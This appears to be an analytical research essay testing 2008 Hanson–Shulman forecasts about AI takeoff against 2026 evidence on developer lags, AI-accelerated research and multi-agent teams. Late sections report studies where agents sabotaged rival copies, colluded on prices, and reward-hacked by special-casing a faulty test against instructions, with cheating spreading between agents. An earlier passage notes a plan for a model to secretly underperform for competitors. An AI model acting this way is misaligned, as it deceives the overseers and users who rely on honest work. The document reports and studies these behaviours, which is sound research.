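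A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a model's ability depends on the computing power behind it multiplied by how efficiently its developer uses that power, and that the leader's total grows tenfold a year. If a follower's total is smaller by a factor G, it reaches the leader's current level after

L = 12 × ln G / ln 10 months

as long as its own total grows equally fast. The table assumes that training on a rival's outputs makes a follower four times as efficient, in line with Epoch AI's guess of a gain of several times.

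| Follower's computing power | Without the rival's outputs | With them |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the leader's | 12 months | 5 months |
| A twentieth of the leader's | 16 months | 8 months |

The growth rate is invented, so the exact figures mean little. But halving a follower's computing power adds less than four months to its lag, while cutting off its access to the leader's outputs adds about seven months.

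### What slows copying down

Hanson listed legal barriers to sharing information or inputs among the things that widen the gap between competitors, and the American government is now deliberately building such barriers. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, data centres need a licence to use advanced AI chips to supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month. Chinese developers had been renting chips abroad that they could not import. Unnamed sources told The Business Times in November that if Moonshot loses this access completely, it expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more.

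Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November that the Chinese lag could reach nine months, citing the export controls and a crackdown on training on rivals' outputs. That would still be just within Hanson's year. *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that Chinese companies could smuggle chips or eventually make enough of their own, and its forecast of the gap is much less certain beyond the next two or three years.

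Companies also protect their leads. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek after adjusting for local prices, which makes it harder for rivals to hire them away. Anthropic planned to make Claude Fable 5 secretly perform worse for people using it to develop competing AI, but dropped the plan in June. Openly refusing such requests would be less deceptive, but developers who know they have been refused can try another account.

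The most effective protection is not to release a model. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations in April 2026 and launched a model of the same class for general use in June. A rival could not have trained on Mythos Preview's outputs in between. Benchmarks of public models also leave out unreleased ones, so a company's real lead may be a few months longer than its scores suggest.

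Hanson and Yudkowsky record that Shulman thought companies could keep technical secrets for at least a few months. He also noted that the Manhattan Project hid its work from the Nazis more successfully than from the Soviet Union, because many of its scientists sympathised with communism. AI companies employ people from many countries who often move between rivals, so their methods should be hard to hide for long, though the models themselves are easier to guard.

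### Who can afford to lead

Computing power is much more concentrated than knowledge. According to a White House report cited by Osmonbekov, the United States has 74% of the world's computing power. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (the Chinese developer of GLM-5.2, also called Z.ai) combined, and OpenAI spent more still. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon own many of the data centres and spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year adding to them.

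Developers that copy others still need to spend on experiments. Developers use most of their computing power for experiments, including MiniMax and Zhipu, which can learn from others but still have to find out which details work at their own scale.

Only some of the companies with the best models also have the most chips. Anthropic rents much of its computing power, and OpenAI depends heavily on Microsoft. Hanson thought this kind of dependence was one factor that would keep competitors closer together, because a winner's gains also go to its suppliers. But it also gives suppliers bargaining power. If chips stay scarce, their owners could decide which developer gets to train the next model.

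### What kind of competition this is

Developers a few months behind the frontier compete much as Hanson expected. Axios reported in *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) that Chinese open-weight models from five companies held the top five places by weekly use in July on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models. Larridin, a firm that measures how companies use AI, told Osmonbekov that Chinese models handle around 75% of engineering tasks reasonably well at a fifth of the price of American models. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, think the newest ones can do many of the coding tasks that drove Anthropic's growth. But OpenRouter's rankings overstate their share of the market, because most people who use Claude don't go through OpenRouter. Few of the American businesses in Ramp's spending data used Chinese models.

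Three American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have the strongest public models. The table lists evidence that could distinguish between the competition Hanson forecast, dominance by a few firms, and the single leader Shulman feared.

| Evidence | Many competitors | A few dominant firms | One leader pulling away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lag of the second-best company | Weeks or months | Weeks or months | Longer with each generation |
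| Lag of the tenth-best company | Shrinking | Steady or growing | Growing |
| Price of the best model | Near its running cost | Well above its running cost | None, because the leader stops selling it |
| Ownership of AI chips | Widely spread | A handful of companies | One company or government |

Late 2026 looks most like the middle column. The three leading companies are level, their followers have stayed several months behind for years, and customers pay Anthropic much more than it costs to serve them. The outcome is multipolar because three companies are competing, but that is far fewer than the dozens of groups Hanson describes racing to the first emulation.

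There is little sign yet of a single leader. Such a leader would probably keep its best model for its own researchers for a year or more, instead of overtaking its rivals by only a few weeks. So far developers have mostly sold their models within months, as Hanson expected, partly because they need the money to pay for computing power. A company that could earn enough without selling its best model would be freer to keep it private, as Shulman proposed. Government restrictions could have a similar effect if they stopped public sales of risky models but allowed companies to use them internally.

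### How far governments have stepped in

Shulman thought it absurd that a firm could get far with emulations before a government took it over. In April 2026, the Five Eyes alliance of English-speaking intelligence services warned that AI able to cripple governments and businesses was months away. But American officials have responded to AI by restricting companies rather than taking ownership of them.

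The most direct intervention came in June, when Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from every customer after the government objected that the models' safeguards could be bypassed. According to *DiffusionGemma breaks 1,000 tokens/second*, a DeepLearning.AI newsletter, Anthropic thought the flaw was minor and argued that applying the same standard to everyone would effectively stop new releases. But it complied while it negotiated, and by the autumn it was selling newer versions of Fable.

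The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is closer to what Shulman had in mind, because it concerns who controls the machines. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. The Next Web reported in October that a federal appeals court had upheld the designation by two votes to one, with the majority agreeing that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Shulman expected a state with this worry to seize the company and test the copies' loyalty itself, but the Pentagon tried to keep the company's products out of its supply chain.

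Congress has not given the government much more power. *The strongest AI bills yet*, which the newsletter Transformer published in December, describes three major proposals, none of which has become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. One, the SAFE AI Act, would also place government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on how fast AI abilities grow. President Trump told foreign leaders in November that "we oppose any form of robust regulation," Bloomberg reported.

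Some of the pressure for control comes from AI companies and their employees. In July, more than 1,100 AI company employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, with support from the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In November, he announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. He also proposed a law that would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

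The measured gaps show why he wants a law. A developer with a seven-month lead would lose about two-fifths of it by waiting 90 days alone. If all American companies waited and Chinese ones didn't, the United States would lose the same share of its lead. Only an agreement that covered both countries would leave their relative positions unchanged, and it would need a way to check what each side was doing. This is close to the treaty with inspections that Shulman preferred to an arms race.

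Nationalisation would mean the government owning a developer or running its work, and the United States is still far from that. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, and none of the three bills would transfer ownership. But Shulman's prediction was about a president who saw that machines were about to replace most workers and upset the military balance. Present models have done neither, so the prediction has not yet been properly tested. The government would be much closer to nationalisation if it reserved the strongest models for its own use, took control of the data centres that train them, or decided which researchers could work on them.

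## Machine researchers improving machine minds

Amodei proposes that developers wait before using a much stronger model to build the next one, which makes sense only if models speed up research on their successors. Shulman made the same assumption about emulations in 2008. In the simplified version of his equation, r measures how strongly a project's growing knowledge increases the number of researchers it can run on the same hardware. Progress slows if r is below 1 and accelerates if it is above 1. Nobody can measure r for emulations, but there is now some evidence about language models. These models speed up AI research, though probably not yet by enough for progress to keep accelerating without more chips.

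### Whole researchers or parts of the job

The first emulation cheap enough to replace an engineer could do the engineer's whole job. A project with 5,000 staff and enough chips for 5,000 copies could double its team within days, and the copies could choose experiments as well as program them. Language models have instead taken over research one part at a time, starting with writing code. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". People therefore still limit the pace of research, and the research team does not multiply all at once.

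Emulations would also be harder to improve than language models. Hanson expected engineers to cut the cost of running emulations a great deal at first, but thought further gains "would quickly get hard to find", which suggests an r well below 1. Developers retrain language models every few months, and a new model can be cheaper to run and better at research.

An emulation project could use a software shortcut as soon as it had tested it, but a new language model may take three months to train. Better ideas about training that arrive in the meantime have to wait for the next run. If a new generation arrives every four months and each one makes research 20% faster, the pace of research rises by 73% a year.

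### How much faster researchers work

People are bad at judging how much AI helps them. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, recalls that open-source developers in an early 2025 METR trial thought AI had sped them up by about 20%, when it had slowed them down by about 20%. When METR tried to update the result, many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR (2026) concluded in February that AI's effect on developers' speed had probably improved since the trial, but that the new data were very weak evidence of how much.

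Anthropic surveyed its staff in March 2026, and the median employee reported producing four times as much with AI as without it. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, asks what the survey question was and how long people spent answering it.

Kwa tried to avoid relying on self-reports by using the amount of code merged. Anthropic said that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and a standard production function describes their work, their output is multiplied by 8^0.5, or about 2.8. Kwa lowered this to about 2.5 because AI probably helps less with the most important code. If AI also writes nearly twice as many lines for the same job, as the 2025 trial weakly suggested, the figure falls to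 about 2.

A laboratory speeds up by less than its researchers do, because it also needs computing power. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research suggested that the overall pace is roughly labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Under that rule, researchers who get 2.5 times as much done with the same compute raise the pace to about 1.7 times what it was. Doubling the pace would require them to get about 3.5 times as much done.

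METR's November assessment estimated the pace more directly. Its evaluators spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on unreleased models. They found that Anthropic's scores on its own version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous 19 months (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They were confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speedup, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. On that guess, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level, the same as the result from Kwa's and Greenblatt's figures.

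Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.) But METR's higher estimate is fragile. It falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers, and ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion.

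A rival explanation is that training models to reason at length gives a one-time boost, which Anthropic got later than OpenAI. nostalgebraist (2024) suggests this in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of comments begun that year. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company started this training, and Anthropic's models sped up similarly only in late 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also finds that the industry's speed-up coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, though one of its four measures shows no speed-up.

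METR agrees that causes other than AI probably mattered in late 2025. A one-time boost would leave Anthropic's progress faster but steady, whereas models that do more and more of the research should keep speeding it up. A year of data is not enough to distinguish these two cases.

### What OpenAI's loss figures show

A model's *pretraining loss* measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, before developers train it further on practice tasks. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, so lower is better. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026) reports the losses of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model that produced major mathematical results about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct next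 token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the last of these models.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities once loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the recent rate and almost three years at the old one.

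Machine researchers may not be the cause of the speedup. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed for two years to make its pretraining runs much bigger, then fixed the problem in early 2026. This let it apply two years of ordinary human research at once, on computers it already had. If so, the old rate was unusually slow and the new one unusually fast, and the average from GPT-3.5 to the 0.76 model, roughly 0.06 a year, might be a better guide than either.

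Loss also does not measure a large part of progress. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and notes there that it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward good results on practice tasks. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on the capabilities index. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, that gap equals about 19 months of progress.

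The reverse is also possible, since the capabilities index shows no break to match the sudden fall in loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes one hypothesis from METR researchers, that models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens.

Pachocki thinks an "avalanche" of advances in pretraining, similar to the one AI has brought about in mathematics, is conceivable as soon as 2027. But OpenAI's agents can find out whether a training method works only by training something with it, which takes much more compute than a mathematician's agents need to check a proof.

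### When minds have to wait for experiments

Suppose a laboratory gets ten times as many researchers but no more chips, so each researcher has a tenth as much computing power. The extra researchers can plan each experiment more carefully, look for bugs before it starts, stop failing runs early and test ideas on smaller models. If these methods work well, thinking is a good substitute for experiments. If an idea has to be tried at full scale before anyone can judge it, most of the new researchers will be waiting for chips.

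Economists describe this with a formula. Let L be the amount of research labour and C the computing power for experiments, each measured so that today's level is 1. The pace of research is

Y = (½ L^ρ + ½ C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, is high when one input easily replaces the other and close to zero when research needs them in fixed proportions. At σ = 1 the formula becomes Y = √(L × C). The table holds C at 1 and increases only the number of minds.

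| Substitution | σ | Pace with 10 times the minds | Pace with 100 times the minds | Highest possible pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2 | 4.3 | 30 | no limit |
| Medium | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| Hard | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| Very hard | 0.25 | 1.26 | 1.26 | 1.26 |

When it is hard to substitute minds for chips, the first tenfold increase in minds brings 80% of the maximum gain from adding minds. If chips also increased tenfold, the pace would be ten times today's in every row.

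METR's finding counts against the last row. If AI labour accounts for most of a near-doubling at Anthropic, and growth in training compute did not speed up, extra minds must be worth more than 26%. Davidson reads the finding the same way but thinks milder bottlenecks remain plausible.

The evidence cannot settle this yet, because two versions of the formula can agree almost exactly about the next tenfold increase in minds and still disagree widely about an intelligence explosion. Greenblatt's rule amounts to medium substitution with a weight of 0.55 on labour and 0.45 on computing power. Someone who expects bottlenecks might choose hard substitution but give computing power a weight of only 0.2. With ten times the minds, Greenblatt's rule gives a pace of 3.5 and the bottleneck version 3.6. With 100 times the minds, they give 12.6 and 4.8, and the bottleneck version can never exceed 5.

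Kwa's code figures give some indirect evidence about whether one kind of research work can substitute for another. If coding and all other research had to grow in fixed proportions, and coding used to take half of researchers' time, instant coding could at most double their code output. Anthropic's staff produce eight times as much code, so if the extra code is useful, the proportions are not fixed. Some of it may be barely useful, though. Kwa's examples from METR include redoing a project's entire statistical method for a single check. The argument also covers only substitution between two kinds of labour, not whether labour can replace chips.

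In practice, laboratories keep adding chips. Kwa says their computing power is tripling every year, which under Greenblatt's rule speeds up research by a factor of about 1.6 each year without any help from AI. A shortage of computing power would limit how much a sudden increase in machine researchers could add to this. That limit matters more for Shulman's project, which gets its researchers all at once.

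### Choosing better experiments

A laboratory could also get around the limit by learning more from each experiment. Researchers call the ability to choose good problems and experiments *research taste*. *Tastybench*, a 2025 essay, quotes the forecast *AI 2027*, which predicted "sharply diminishing returns due to hardware and latency bottlenecks" unless AI became better than people at selecting experiments.

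In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured part of this ability. They wrote eight new research tasks, such as choosing training data for a small language model, and gave each researcher, human or model, 40 hours on one H100 chip. Researchers could only describe experiments and interpret the results. The same coding agent ran the experiments for everyone, so programming skill did not affect the comparison. At least two of the 24 recruited experts attempted each task, and the best human attempt was the baseline.

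If the best expert needs 40 hours of chip time to reach a score and a model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

In the hard-substitution row of the table, raising the effective amount of experiments 2.3-fold along with the tenfold increase in minds would lift the pace from 1.8 to 3.7. Using the 2.3 figure this way is optimistic, because the tasks ran on one chip and took minutes to score, and because Jaffe and Sherburn measured how much sooner a model reaches a result when experiments run one after another, not how many fewer chips it needs.

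Other results from the same study are less dramatic. The models' final scores, regardless of speed, have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. However, the sample was too small to be sure of the drop, and the experts had never faced the harder version.

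None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn had classified contained a genuinely new component. The experts' submissions didn't either, so this is better evidence of the limits of 40 chip-hours than of a lack of originality in models. The strongest experts measured how much results varied by chance and ignored improvements smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check.

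The study leaves out the choice of problem, where models look weaker. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the researchers agreed with one another an estimated 77% of the time. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six models write over 90,000 proposals based on the literature available in 2025, then compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The models got the broad directions right but were far off on specific approaches. However, this test would penalise a good idea that no human had thought of.

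### Which case the present resembles

Fast, steady progress doesn't by itself show that r is about 1, because Shulman's equation holds hardware fixed and developers keep buying chips. If r were 0.5, progress would slow on fixed hardware. But if computing power tripled every year, knowledge would settle into growing ninefold a year, doubling about every four months. To find r, researchers have to separate AI's contribution from the effect of the extra chips.

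Tom Cunningham and colleagues attempted this in *The economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026). As Jaffe and Sherburn restate the result, algorithmic progress sustains itself only if each extra point on the capabilities index raises research effort by about 17%. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that AI was raising it by about 9% per point, which resembles the case with r below 1, but they left out research taste. Jaffe and Sherburn calculated that the best models' taste makes experiments about 16% more productive with each point. That would be enough for self-sustaining progress under most of Cunningham's assumptions if AI directed every experiment and no research money went to people.

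If a third of research spending still went to people, the loop would sustain itself only under the more favourable half of those assumptions, and not at all if experiments took more than about 30% of spending. AI companies use most of their computing power for experiments, so they would probably have to automate nearly all research work before the loop could sustain itself. Language models are most likely in the slowing case now, though growing hardware makes the slowdown hard to see, and they could move into the accelerating case later.

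Forecasters disagree about how soon AI could speed up its own improvement. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a model in which improving taste alone can make each doubling of research speed come faster than the last. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their measured trend into the model, the share of simulations in which this happens rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that taste in choosing problems improves as fast as taste in choosing experiments. Davidson has become more confident that AI will soon automate AI research, but thinks the question of whether progress would then accelerate "could still go either way."

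Even if r stays below 1, a burst of progress could last a long time. If Shulman's project, with 5,000 researcher-years of knowledge and 5,000 researchers, suddenly had ten times as many researchers, its knowledge would at first grow ten times as fast. Growth would then slow as ideas got harder to find, returning to its old rate after 0.9/(1 − r) years. If r is 0.25, the burst lasts 14 months and knowledge grows about 22-fold. If r is 0.5, it lasts 22 months and knowledge grows 100-fold. If r is 0.8, it lasts four and a half years and knowledge grows 100,000-fold, provided software can improve that far. A shortage of chips for experiments would make the burst smaller.

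## How copies work together

A company that can copy its workers still has to decide how long to keep each copy, which copies should work together and who will manage them. Hanson expected copies that last less than a day to do most of the work, about a thousand large clans to earn most of the pay, and firms to become bigger and better run. Shulman expected copies of one person to be much more united than Hanson did. Companies now run teams of hundreds or thousands of language-model agents, which provides some evidence of how copies behave in groups.

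### Hanson's workplace

A spur is a copy of a worker that is made at the beginning of the day and ends or retires before the day is over. Many spur tasks take about an hour of the copy's own time. Hanson estimates that spurs cut the cost of work by a factor of two or three. Part of the saving comes from spurs not resting, whereas he expects ordinary emulations to work perhaps 12 hours of each day they experience.

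The drawback is that whatever a spur learns disappears with it. Suppose an hour's task costs $2 with an ordinary worker and $1 with a spur. The spur is the better choice unless the experience would add at least $1 to the total value of the worker's future hours. It is probably worth a lawyer remembering her first merger but not her four-hundredth. Hanson thinks emulations will see the end of a spur as a part of their lives they choose not to remember, rather than as a death.

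Hanson expects most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive clans, each made up of copies of one person and known by a single name, such as John. Clan members would trust one another more than identical twins do today, so they would borrow, negotiate pay and take part in politics as a group. Employers would also copy whole teams, presumably because people who already work well together are worth more than strangers. In jobs that need many similar workers, the members of a team would start and end together and almost never split up. They would be similar in traits such as age but think in different ways.

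Trust also helps firms grow. If a clan has a good reputation with a firm and owns part of it, its members gain little from gaming the firm's performance reviews and can concentrate on being useful. Hanson expects firms to have more specialised jobs, higher market shares and lower markups than firms have today. But he expects clan members to favour one another so strongly that firms will need strict rules against nepotism.

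Shulman's superorganisms are much more tightly knit, since their members would accept deletion for the group. He also explained how an ordinary person might found one. Suppose Ann cares only about her own future, including the futures of any copies she becomes. If she is about to split into two and cares equally about both, she will want each to care about the other as much as about itself, and would gladly pay for training to make them do so. According to Shulman, such a group could also limit its own copying and keep its earnings high without a court to enforce the limit.

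### Agents as spurs and clans

Coding agents already use something like spurs. An agent with a side task can start a second agent, give it a short brief, read its report and close it. Agents don't need rest, so the saving comes from processing less text. Suppose an agent has 50,000 tokens of files and notes, which it rereads before every step, and the side task takes 20 steps of 500 tokens each. If the agent does the task itself, it processes about 1.1 million tokens. A sub-agent that starts with a 5,000-token brief processes about 200,000, less than a fifth as many, though discounts for rereading stored text would narrow the difference in cost. As with a spur, anything the sub-agent noticed but left out of its report is lost unless someone goes through the transcript.

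Agents also seem to be better at this kind of work than at being colleagues. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes them as efficient when one can treat another as a tool, making a clear request and getting a clear result, and as having trouble when they must deal with one another as long-lived peers.

Work is more concentrated among a few models than Hanson expected among clans. Three companies sell the strongest public models, and each model does thousands of kinds of work, so there is little need for a thousand specialists. Language models don't age, but they go out of date quickly because customers soon switch when a better one comes out. Hanson thinks emulations become inflexible with experience and have to retire within a few centuries of their own time. For a kilo-em, which runs a thousand times faster than a human, two centuries is about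 ten weeks on the calendar.

### Two very large proofs

Mathematicians have had the most success with large teams of agents. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in 1995, and in September 2026 Anthropic published a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, reports that dozens of agents wrote the 13 million lines of code in 11 days, using about 6 billion tokens. According to Anthropic, humans occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but they wrote none of the mathematics apart from a one-line statement of the theorem.

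Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that kept a chart linking each statement to the smaller statements it depends on. An agent could ask which pieces were ready to prove and work on one in its own file. Anthropic says the platform also kept a plain-language description of each theorem so agents could find and reuse one another's results.

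In November, Martin and his colleagues repeated the proof without Prove2Me or a researcher directing the work. One lead agent assigned tasks to 999 helpers, and the agents claimed work and shared notes through an ordinary database. They finished in 28.7 hours with a third as many tokens as the first proof took, and the new proof was a seventh as long. It is hard to tell how much the extra agents helped, because the team also had a newer model and started with 47 results from the first proof. The agents probably spent much of the run waiting for Lean or for one another, since two billion tokens spread over 1,000 agents and 28.7 hours is about 19 tokens a second each, and leading models can write about 70.

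Axiom Math, a company that builds AI for mathematics, formalized a bigger proof, the classification of finite simple groups. The classification lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, and about 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days and produced 43.1 million lines of Lean. They had to resolve 34 noteworthy problems in the published record. People were more involved than in Anthropic's proofs. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 human contributors.

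Proofs in Lean suit teams of agents unusually well. Once Lean has accepted a result, any agent can build on it without knowing or trusting the agent that wrote it. The firms in Hanson's forecast get some of the same benefit from the reputations of clans. Most other work has no comparable way to check results, and the results of adding agents are much more mixed.

### Where more agents help

Searching for bugs is easy to divide among agents. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. With Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while agents working separately found 21 using 6.5 million. The group found about three times as many flaws per token, but the separate agents searched only each project's core code, and roughly half of the flaws the group found were elsewhere. Within the core code, Anthropic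 judged the two methods about equally efficient. Only 12 flaws turned up with both methods, so using both would be better than using twice as many tokens on either.

Building something together is harder. Anthropic also asked groups of agents to build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours. Groups of 80 agents got a smaller share of their proposed changes into the program than groups of 10, and the drop was steep for older models. Eighty agents running Claude Opus 4.6 proposed 980 changes and finished few of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mostly by working in separate files. Only Claude Sonnet 5 both shared files and got most of its changes accepted. Appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference, and all the games were bad.

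A single agent often does better than a group. In another of Anthropic's tests, four agents chose between two options, such as job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and each agent also had private facts that mattered. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of other models did so 17 to 36% of the time. One agent that had all the facts was right nearly every time. Human committees make the same mistake, so a committee of emulations probably would too.

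*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that act for different people, for example to split a budget or place a group food order. In all four settings, the group did worse when each person had an agent than when one agent served everybody. Some teams stalled as they grew. Naming a leader and stating priorities clearly helped agents share a budget. Food orders went better when agents could not order until they had read their messages.

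Copies of one model also tend to have the same ideas. When 30 agents started an early version of the game project at the same moment, 18 of them chose the same name for their branch of the code. This is a serious problem for checking work. If three reviewers each miss one bug in ten, only one bug in a thousand gets past all three when their mistakes are unrelated, but one in ten does when they are copies that miss the same bugs. Hanson's teams would have this problem less because their members come from different clans. A company using one model has to create variety by giving the copies different instructions or information.

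### Whether copies are loyal to one another

Shulman's superorganism needs members that share aims, but copies that think alike don't necessarily share them. Anthropic created a conflict by asking three copies of the same model to convert a program, each into a different language. At first, none knew about the others. The copies soon assumed that someone was sabotaging them and retaliated. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival processes and disguised their own code as another agent's.

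Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of runs, while most runs with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Three copies of Opus 4.6 are as closely related as three copies of Mythos 5, so being copies can't explain the difference.

Copies do cooperate when it is profitable. Anthropic had three to eight agents compete as sellers, each trying to maximise its own profit. Those with a private channel had agreed on minimum prices by the third round, and those without one matched prices to the penny by watching public listings. People selling the same product have the same reason to collude, so the resemblance to a clan cartel may not come from the agents being copies. But in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents all defected at the same time and lost out, even though they could talk to one another.

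In Martin's proof, 1,000 agents worked towards one goal because their instructions gave them that goal. This weakens Shulman's prediction that copies will unite of their own accord, but it does less to ease his fears. A government that owned every copy could give them all the same order, and they would only have to obey it, whether or not they cared about one another.

### How cheating spreads

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested how much a copy's behaviour depends on what other agents do. Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in the grading to get a passing score. In 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, each agent had to write a program, but one of the visible tests was wrong, so a correct program would fail it. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test, and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't finish.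 An agent could honestly fail the test or report it, or it could cheat by writing code that recognised the faulty test and gave the wrong answer it required.

Most of the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and 7% of them cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could open a file of their teammates' earlier work, usually with a label showing whether the grader had accepted it.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
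|---|---|
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat that the grader had accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

The rows come from three experiments, so small differences would mean little, but these are large. Agents seem to treat acceptance as permission to cheat. Even among lone agents that saw no cheat, 30 of 68 cheated after reading that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Seeing a cheat also shows agents a method that works, which may be why some copy it after a rejection.

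The copies share a tendency to assume that whatever passes is allowed. This isn't a shared aim, since copying a cheat didn't benefit the agent that wrote it. If agents copied out of loyalty, a recommendation from the cheater should have made them more likely to copy, but 53 of 84 agents cheated with the recommendation and 54 of 84 without it. When an honest teammate posted a warning instead, only 18 of 84 cheated.

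Claude Opus 5.5 behaved differently, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. This is encouraging both for an employer who wants trustworthy copies and for Shulman's imagined dictator, who would test them in much the same way. But 84 cases without cheating can't rule out a cheating rate of up to about 3.6%, or 36,000 cheats in a million runs.

Vaid also planted one cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the others 2%. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so how far cheating spreads depends heavily on the task. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and cheating may spread differently in workplaces.

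One result supports Shulman's idea of replacing copies before their values drift. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated if the first agent had seen the cheat and 32% if it had started with an empty record, so starting afresh removed most of the habit. But a fresh agent would probably pick up the habit again if it opened a team file that still contained the cheat, so an employer would have to remove the cheat from shared records as well as replace the agents.

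### Cost, family and reputation

Hanson's prediction about spurs rests mainly on the cost of hardware. It applies more easily to agents than to emulations, because an employer of emulations has to find people who are comfortable with a copy of them ending that night, while a company can close a sub-agent without finding a willing person first. The prediction that a few clans will dominate also applies to agents, because it is cheaper to train one excellent worker and copy it than to train many different ones.

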